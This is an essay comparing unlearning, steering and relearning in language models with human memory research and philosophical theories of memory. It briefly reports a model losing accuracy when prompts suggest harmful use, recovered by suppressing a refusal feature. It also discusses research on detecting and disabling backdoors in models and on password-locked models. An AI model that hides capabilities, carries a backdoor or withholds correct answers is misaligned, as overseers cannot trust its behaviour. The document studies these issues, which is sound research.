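A probe reads the answer from the network's activity through its own trained weights, whereas with steering the network's own later layers still have to produce the answer, so whatever steering restores must be in a form the network can use. Xiang and colleagues' steering direction was also the same for every question and came from other researchers' data, so it couldn't have supplied the individual answers. The same is true of Palit and colleagues' correction for the shared shift in spurious forgetting.

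Steering also works in a case where the model certainly had the knowledge. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement suggesting the user would use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The weights hadn't changed, so the model can't have lost any knowledge. Turning down a single internal feature associated with refusal brought accuracy back to 93%. Goel and colleagues describe the work as preliminary, but a gain of 45 points on questions with varying answers is hard to explain as luck.

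A direction that can be used to detect a behavior may be useless for changing it. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models by steering along a probe direction built from questions that Anthropic had used to detect such behavior. This worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't normally know the trigger. The first direction failed even though all 16 models contained backdoors, so such a failure doesn't prove that a model has none.

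Failed steering, like a failed probe, is therefore weak evidence of erasure. The half of Qwen's lost knowledge that Xiang and colleagues didn't recover could be gone, or it could be suppressed in a way that steering along one direction can't reverse. Successful steering needs checking too. Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers, so a model might regain its old score on such a test and still be unable to explain any of the answers.

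## Where the comparison with human knowledge holds and fails

Psychologists have found savings, meaning faster relearning, in people who could neither recall nor recognize what they had once learned, and neuroscientists have restored lost memories in mice by activating particular brain cells. These experiments resemble those on relearning and steering in networks and share some of their weaknesses. They also help in judging the philosophers' cases, which stipulate how much someone has forgotten.

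### Savings for pairs that people fail to recognize

Ebbinghaus measured savings for whole lists, so some of his savings could have come from syllables he still remembered. The psychologist Thomas Nelson found a way to study only the forgotten items. Groninger and Groninger (1980) describe his method in *A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures*. People learn pairs of numbers and words, such as 17–QUEEN, and take a test some weeks later. The experimenter leaves some of the pairs they miss unchanged and shuffles the rest into new pairs. People then study both kinds. The numbers and words are equally familiar in both, so if people learn the unchanged pairs better, this suggests they retained something of the old links. Zhou's control for language models works similarly.

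In 1978, Nelson found savings even for pairs that people had neither recalled nor recognized. Groninger and Groninger suspected that his procedure had put recognition at a disadvantage, because his participants had originally practised recalling the words. They repeated the experiment with 35 students who practised recognizing them instead. Two to four weeks later, the students tried twice to recall each of 20 words and then tried to match all the numbers to the words. After one more look at the pairs, they scored as follows on those they had failed to recall or recognize:

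| Test after relearning | Unchanged pairs | Shuffled pairs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recall within 8 seconds | 38.3% | 25.3% |
| Recall without a time limit | 38.3% | 31.3% |
| Recognition | 46.0% | 33.7% |

The students had therefore kept something that two recall tests and a recognition test had missed. The gap may exaggerate how much this memory helped them, because having learned 17–QUEEN could make 17–BOOK harder to learn. But such interference would also be a sign that the old link had survived.

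What survived may have been something other than a weaker version of the link between number and word. Groninger and Groninger suggest that a student might have learned 49–MONEY by thinking of the gold rush of 1849. Weeks later, 49 alone no longer reminds the student of the gold rush, but 49 and MONEY together do, and the student can use the idea again to relearn the pair. When a network relearns faster, it is similarly unclear in what form the earlier learning survives.

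Savings for a skill can last for decades. *Two case studies of very long-term retention* (Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues, 2021) reports on co-author Denis Cousineau, who spent 74 hours in 1998 and 1999 searching displays for unfamiliar shapes. After 22 years without practice, he started at about the speed he had originally reached in the twelfth session. He then trained on new shapes of the same kind. He had to learn to search for these, but he was still better at it than he had been as a beginner, probably because he had learned how to do such tasks in general. Testing him on new shapes helped separate this general skill from his memory of the old ones.

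People can also recover forgotten material without relearning it. *Free-lunch learning and directional distributions in artificial neural networks* (Jupp and Stone, 2008) describes a 2001 experiment by Stone, Hunkin and Hornby in which people learned where the letters were on a scrambled keyboard. After a period of forgetting, they relearned some of the positions, and their knowledge of the others improved too. Not every study of this kind has found the effect.

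Letter positions are also less independent than strangers' birthdays, because two letters can't share a key. If someone has 20 letters to place on 20 keys and learns where 10 of them go, the chance of guessing another letter's position rises from 1 in 20 to 1 in 10. A comparison with people who had never learned the other positions would show how much of the improvement came from elimination.

In Jupp and Stone's mathematical analysis of linear networks, forgotten material generally recovers as in the keyboard result if the weights have shifted randomly, but not if they have decayed. If brains worked the same way, the keyboard result would be evidence against the idea that forgetting is simple fading. But Jupp and Stone think their model is almost certainly too simple to represent a brain adequately.

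### Forgotten childhood languages

Children adopted into another country often lose their first language completely, as far as they can tell. In *Brain imaging of language plasticity in adopted adults*, Pallier, Dehaene and colleagues (2003) tested Korean-born adults who had grown up in French families. The adoptees did no better on tests of Korean than French people who had never been exposed to it.

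Studies that included some retraining have often found a difference. In *Preserved implicit knowledge of a forgotten childhood language*, Bowers, Mattys and Gage (2009) tested English speakers who had known some Hindi or Zulu as children. The participants showed no memory of the vocabulary, but those under 40 could relearn difficult distinctions between the sounds of the language. Those over 40, and young people without the childhood exposure, learned nothing from the same training.

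Choi, Cutler and Broersma (2017), in *Early development of abstract language knowledge*, compared 29 Dutch adults adopted from Korea with 29 other Dutch adults. The adoptees recognized 46% of the Korean childhood words on a test, and the controls 48%, so the adoptees showed no sign of conscious knowledge of Korean. Over 10 to 12 days, both groups practised telling apart three Korean consonants that all resemble a Dutch *t*. Both groups started out equally bad, but the adoptees improved faster, especially in the first half of the training. Korean listeners also judged that the adoptees' pronunciation of the consonants improved more, although the training had covered only listening.

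Fourteen of the adoptees had left Korea before they were six months old, too young to have spoken any words. They gained as much from the training as those who had left at 17 months or later. Choi and colleagues conclude that the adoptees had retained abstract knowledge of Korean sounds. Memories of individual sounds would presumably have given those who left later an advantage, because they had heard more Korean, and would not so easily have helped with pronunciation.

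*Enhanced processing of a lost language* tests whether early contact with two languages had just made the adoptees better listeners. When they only had to judge whether two sounds were the same or different, the adoptees did no better than the controls with either Korean consonants or Japanese syllables. So a general improvement in hearing probably doesn't explain their faster learning. Zhou's wrong-answer history similarly tested whether practice with a question made a model quicker to learn any answer to it.

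These studies suggest that a test for savings can come too late to detect them. Choi and colleagues mention a study that found no difference in sound perception between adoptees and their classmates after about two years of learning Korean. By then the classmates may have caught up. The advantage in Zhou's experiment also faded as relearning went on.

A trace can sometimes be found without relearning. Choi and colleagues also describe a study of 10- to 17-year-olds who had left China as infants and spoke only French. When they heard Chinese tones, their brain activity resembled that of people who spoke both languages and differed from that of people who had only ever known French. An earlier test that used whole sentences and found no difference may therefore have missed one.

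### Memory cells that respond to light

Researchers can intervene in mouse brains much as they do when they steer a network. *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning* describes an experiment by Ryan and colleagues (2015). They gave shocks in a particular box to mice whose brain cells would produce a light-sensitive protein if active during the experience. Shortly afterwards, they injected a drug that interferes with protein production, which prevented the usual strengthening of connections between cells. The mice later showed no memory of the shocks when put back in the box, but the memory returned when the researchers shone light on the light-sensitive cells.

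This is evidence that the mice had stored something they couldn't retrieve by ordinary means. However, the labels recorded which cells were active during the original experience, and without that record nobody would have known where to shine the light. The edits that recovered facts in Palit and colleagues' experiments similarly required the network's original weights.

Later results make the mouse experiment harder to interpret. *Comprehensive protein synthesis inhibition impairs natural and artificial memory recall* (2026) reviews conflicting studies and reports that blocking protein production for six hours abolished both natural recall and recall through artificial activation of the cells. Perhaps a moderate dose leaves a memory stored but hard to reach, while a fuller block prevents the brain from storing it. *Can Forgetting Be Due to Changes in Engram Cell Plasticity?* argues that the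 animals' state also matters, because a second dose just before the test can bring a memory back. If so, the drug works somewhat like the password in a password-locked model.

*Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* examined ordinary forgetting and included an especially useful control. Mice usually forget what they learn in infancy. The study labelled cells in 17-day-old mice while they received shocks. When light activated those cells at 63 days old, the mice froze in fear. Other mice had been in the same box without shocks and had just as many labelled cells, but light did not make them freeze, so the freezing depended on the shocks and not just on the light. The experiment in which Xiang and colleagues steered unlearned models lacked a control of this kind.

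Reactivating labelled cells can also induce memories of things that never happened, as in an experiment listed in the 2026 review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*. A mouse that freezes is presumably afraid, but its freezing doesn't establish that it recalls being shocked.

### Lasting traces and idle knowledge

Martin and Deutscher's requirement of a lasting trace fits a network well. Training changes the weights, and the changed weights persist and help produce later answers. Philosophers had to argue that something in a person connects a past experience to its recall, whereas a developer can save a network's weights after every stage of training and inspect them.

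The comparison is weaker if each memory needs its own trace. Michaelian and Robins explain that Martin and Deutscher's theory treats traces as distinct states with distinct contents, so that one can follow the causal chain behind a particular memory. A network's facts share weights, so it is difficult to identify the trace of one fact, although comparison with a never-trained control can still show whether learning that fact made a difference.

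Martin and Deutscher require the memory trace to supply the content of the memory. Savings alone don't meet this condition, so a network whose earlier training only made a fact easier to learn doesn't remember the fact in their sense. An answer that returns after steering, or after retraining on other, independent facts, comes closer to meeting the condition, because the correct content has to come from the weights.

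A model that nobody is prompting closely resembles Aristotle's person who knows grammar but isn't using it. The knowledge is in the weights, and using it requires no further training. Aristotle doubted that starting to use knowledge counts as alteration, and this fits a model better than a person. Maxcey and colleagues point out that people invariably alter a memory when they retrieve it, by storing something new, whereas answering a prompt does not change a model's weights.

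The comparison is imperfect because Aristotle's knower can use his knowledge whenever he likes, while a model can use its knowledge only when it receives input. This difference matters to whether a model wants or decides anything, but hardly to whether it has the knowledge, since a person in a deep sleep still knows grammar despite being unable to choose to use it.

### The diary and the slave boy

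Retraining a model on facts it has lost resembles the case of the man who forgets a fact and relearns it from his diary, since the text supplies the answer in both. Strictly, the diary case requires the text to come from the learner's own earlier knowledge, as it would if a developer retrained a model on answers the model wrote before unlearning. Retraining on an encyclopedia is closer to a case that Álvarez adapts from Robins, in which Pete loses his memory of a rollercoaster ride and Peggy, who rode beside him, tells him about it from her own point of view.

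A real diarist who failed to recall or recognize the fact might still not have forgotten it completely, as Nelson's experiments showed. To find out, one would have to test whether he learned the diary entry faster than something equally difficult that he had never known.

For his doctoral research in 1954, the psychologist Richard Atkinson memorized lists of adjectives so that he could score other people's attempts to recite them. Sixty-seven years later, Maxcey and colleagues had him learn two lists of words from his dissertation. Half of each list was in the original order, and the other half was scrambled. Atkinson said he hadn't noticed that any of the words came from his dissertation. Over repeated attempts, he correctly anticipated an average of 2.9 words in the original order and 1.6 in the scrambled order.

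Maxcey and colleagues call the result anecdotal, and with one person and two short lists it could easily be chance. If it is real, Atkinson was relearning his lists from an outside source while drawing on something he had kept. Calling this simply relearning would be accurate but would leave out what he had kept, and the same applies to a model that relearns facts faster than its never-trained control.

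Recovery through hints is closer to the *Meno*, in which Socrates leads a slave boy to a result in geometry and concludes that the boy knew it all along. How well this follows depends on what the hints supply. Experiments on human memory can use hints that supply little. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) had people learn lists of up to 48 words grouped into categories. People recalled more words when they saw the category names, especially with long lists and few words in each category. Tulving and Pearlstone inferred that many of the words had been in memory all along. The hint "fruit" doesn't supply the word "apple", though someone who had never seen the list might still guess it.

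Socrates' drawing was a much stronger hint, closer to the step-by-step instructions that Zhao and colleagues gave models for unlearned algorithms. The comparison holds because people and models can work out both geometry and algorithms. It fails, usefully, for an arbitrary fact such as a stranger's birthday, which a model can't deduce.

Socrates also had no way to use a boy who had never acquired the knowledge as a control, because on his theory every soul acquired its knowledge before birth.

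### No original experience

A language model trained on a report of an accident didn't observe the accident, so it can't meet Martin and Deutscher's requirement that someone who remembers an event must have observed it. Models also generally don't recall their training updates, which could be considered events they underwent, just as most people don't recall the lesson in which they learned that Paris is the capital of France.

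The comparison with human knowledge fails seriously for remembered events, because remembering an event ordinarily requires having experienced it. Some philosophers require more. Michaelian and Robins describe a patient, known as RB, who could retrieve information from his past experiences but lacked the sense that the memories were his own. Stanley Klein denies that RB was really remembering, though he would count as remembering under the causal theory. A model that reproduces a report of an accident is further from ordinary remembering than RB was, because its information did not come from experiencing the accident.

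The objection is weak for facts, because people can remember that Plato taught Aristotle without having met either of them. Philosophers have extended the causal theory to this kind of memory, and Sven Bernecker's version concentrates on it. Álvarez notes that the dispute about whether relearning can be remembering has mostly concerned events rather than propositions such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia". So even if that dispute depended on what it is like to relive one's past, this would not affect the question of whether a network still stores a fact. Skills don't require a remembered experience either. Cousineau could have kept his search skill even if he had forgotten every session in which he practised it.

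### Weights that do not fade

Sha, Pereira Nunes and Haller (2024), in *"Forgetting" in Machine Learning and Beyond*, consider it a fundamental difference that forgetting is natural in people but not in machines. Brains forget through several biological processes, including eliminating connections and growing new cells. A file of weights left untouched for ten years does not change. This is true of everything stored in the weights, so the difference applies to facts and skills as well as events.

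It isn't clear how much people forget through time alone, so the absence of such forgetting in networks matters less than it first appears. Maxcey and colleagues favour the view that most failures of long-term memory are failures of retrieval, caused by interference from other material and by changes of context. If they are right, a network training on new material is a fair analogue of a person who goes on living and learning. Groninger and Groninger's students had forgotten roughly as much after two weeks as after four. The participants over 40 who couldn't relearn Hindi or Zulu sounds may have lost them through slow fading, but adults may also find new sounds harder to learn as they age.

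The comparison also fails if human memories never disappear. One theory in psychology distinguishes retrieval strength, how easily a memory comes to mind, from storage strength, how well established it is, and assumes that people lose only retrieval strength. Maxcey and colleagues consider their results mild support for very durable storage but think permanence is probably untestable. Networks can certainly lose stored knowledge. Setting all the weights to zero destroys everything, and in Palit and colleagues' theory, ordinary training on new facts slowly wears away old ones. So even if every human failure to remember is a failure of access, the same can't be assumed of a model.

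### Copies and quasi-memory

Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them in minutes. The copy was never trained, yet it gives the same answers as the original under the same settings, so it is unclear whether it has "retained" what the original learned.

Sydney Shoemaker raised a similar question about people in "Persons and Their Pasts" (1970). We ordinarily say that people can remember only what they experienced themselves. Shoemaker defined a broader notion, quasi-memory, without that restriction. A person quasi-remembers an event if she has an apparent memory of it that was caused in the right way by someone's experience of it. Ordinary memory is the special case in which the experience was her own. Shoemaker wanted to use memory to help explain what makes someone the same person over time, and the explanation would be circular if remembering already required being the same person.

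In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines surgeons copying some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. Jane has never been to Venice, but she now seems to remember walking there. She quasi-remembers Paul's visit rather than remembering it, since she wasn't there.

An exact copy of a model's weights is like Jane with all of Paul's memory traces. It would be odd to say that the copy has to relearn anything, since any prompt that can elicit a fact from the original can also elicit it from the copy. If retention means that the effects of earlier training survive in the weights, it shouldn't matter where those weights are stored.

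The original's traces don't pass directly into a distilled copy, which is a new network trained to imitate the original's outputs. This is why the fresh copies in Lee and colleagues' experiments could be so slow to relearn a missing ability. Such a copy is more like Kent after he has listened to Gray, although probabilities for every possible next word can convey far more than a conversation. Shoemaker required the right kind of causal chain, and one that passes through the outputs looks more like teaching. It therefore seems better to say that a distilled copy has learned what it knows from the original, even when the two give the same answers.

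The puzzle about whose past is being remembered arises only for memories of events. If the surgery left Jane knowing that St Mark's Square is in Venice, or able to speak Italian, nobody would worry about whether that knowledge was really Paul's. Copying a model's facts and skills likewise has mostly practical consequences. For example, a company that removes someone's address from one copy of a model hasn't removed it from the others.

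### Reminding and teaching in one step

If a friend says the first letter of a name and you recall the rest, the friend has reminded you. But if they say the whole name, they may have reminded you or taught you. Fine-tuning on a lost fact is always like hearing the whole name, and it also changes the weights that the experiment is meant to examine.

Experiments on human relearning have this problem too. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, point out that a relearning test presents the answer and so adds to whatever is already in memory. They compare this to combining a 2-gram weight with a 3-gram weight. Someone who sees only that the total tips a scale can't tell how much was there beforehand. Nelson's shuffled pairs avoid this problem by showing how much presenting the answer helps without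 the old link.

Animal researchers have another way to tell whether a reminder revives an old memory or teaches a new one. In *Rescue of long-term memory after reconsolidation blockade*, animals lost their fear of a particular place after injection with a drug that blocks protein production. A reminder shock brought the fear back, even when the researchers gave the drug again after the shock. The drug should have interfered with new lasting learning, so the fear probably came from the old memory.

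Fine-tuning has no such drug, because it works only by changing the weights. Deeb and Roger's test on held-out facts is a good substitute for facts, but the parts of a skill are rarely independent enough for the test to work. The mixture of reminding and teaching therefore weakens the comparison somewhat for facts and considerably for skills. It would also weaken the comparison for remembered events, but the lack of an original experience is already a larger problem there.

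### What counts as trying

We usually judge whether someone has forgotten a name by whether he can recall it when he tries. If he refuses to answer, his silence doesn't show whether he has forgotten it. A model trained to reply "I don't know" gives the same response whether we describe it as refusing or failing, and philosophers don't agree on what it would mean for a model to try to recall something.

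People can give some evidence that they tried to recall an answer even when they fail. Nelson and colleagues asked 32 students general-knowledge questions, then had them compare the ones they missed and choose those whose answers they were most likely to recognize. Their choices were better than chance, though far from perfect. When students gave up without guessing, they had usually searched longer for answers they felt they knew. So a person who fails to recall a name can still report that it is on the tip of her tongue, and the time she spent searching gives that report some support.

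A model that writes out its reasoning also produces something that looks like a search, but this may be a poor sign of effort because training shapes the length and content of that reasoning. Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test requires no claim about effort or intentions, but it is of little use when a model gives the same refusal to every question on a subject, because there is no attempted answer to assess.

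The lack of a settled meaning for "trying" in a neural network causes the most trouble for skills, because we normally define a skill by what someone can do when they try. For facts, researchers can often avoid the notion by testing whether the weights make the right answer more probable than they would have if training had taught a different one. For events, the same test would reveal stored information about what happened, but it couldn't settle whether the model was remembering.

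### A twin that never learned

Choi and colleagues matched the adoptees and controls for age, sex, education, the number of languages they knew and their visits to Korea, and about half of the controls were siblings or partners of adoptees. But the controls didn't share the adoptees' ancestry or early lives. Even a child adopted at birth wouldn't have been a perfect control, because babies begin to learn the sounds of a language in the womb.

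For a model, researchers can build a control that differs only in the material it never saw. This is the one difference that makes the evidence about networks better than the evidence about people. It leaves the comparison between human and network knowledge intact for facts and skills, but it changes what one can reasonably ask for. A psychologist who finds faster relearning in a well-matched group has done about as much as anyone can. Someone who reports the same for a small network without training a control has left out a test that was available. (For the largest models the cost is prohibitive, and their developers are back in roughly the psychologist's position.)

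Researchers can also repeat a relearning experiment on the same network as often as they like by reloading its saved weights. By varying the order of the examples each time, they can tell whether a difference like 2.9 against 1.6 is due to chance. Atkinson could relearn his lists after 67 years only once, because by the end of the session he had learned them again.
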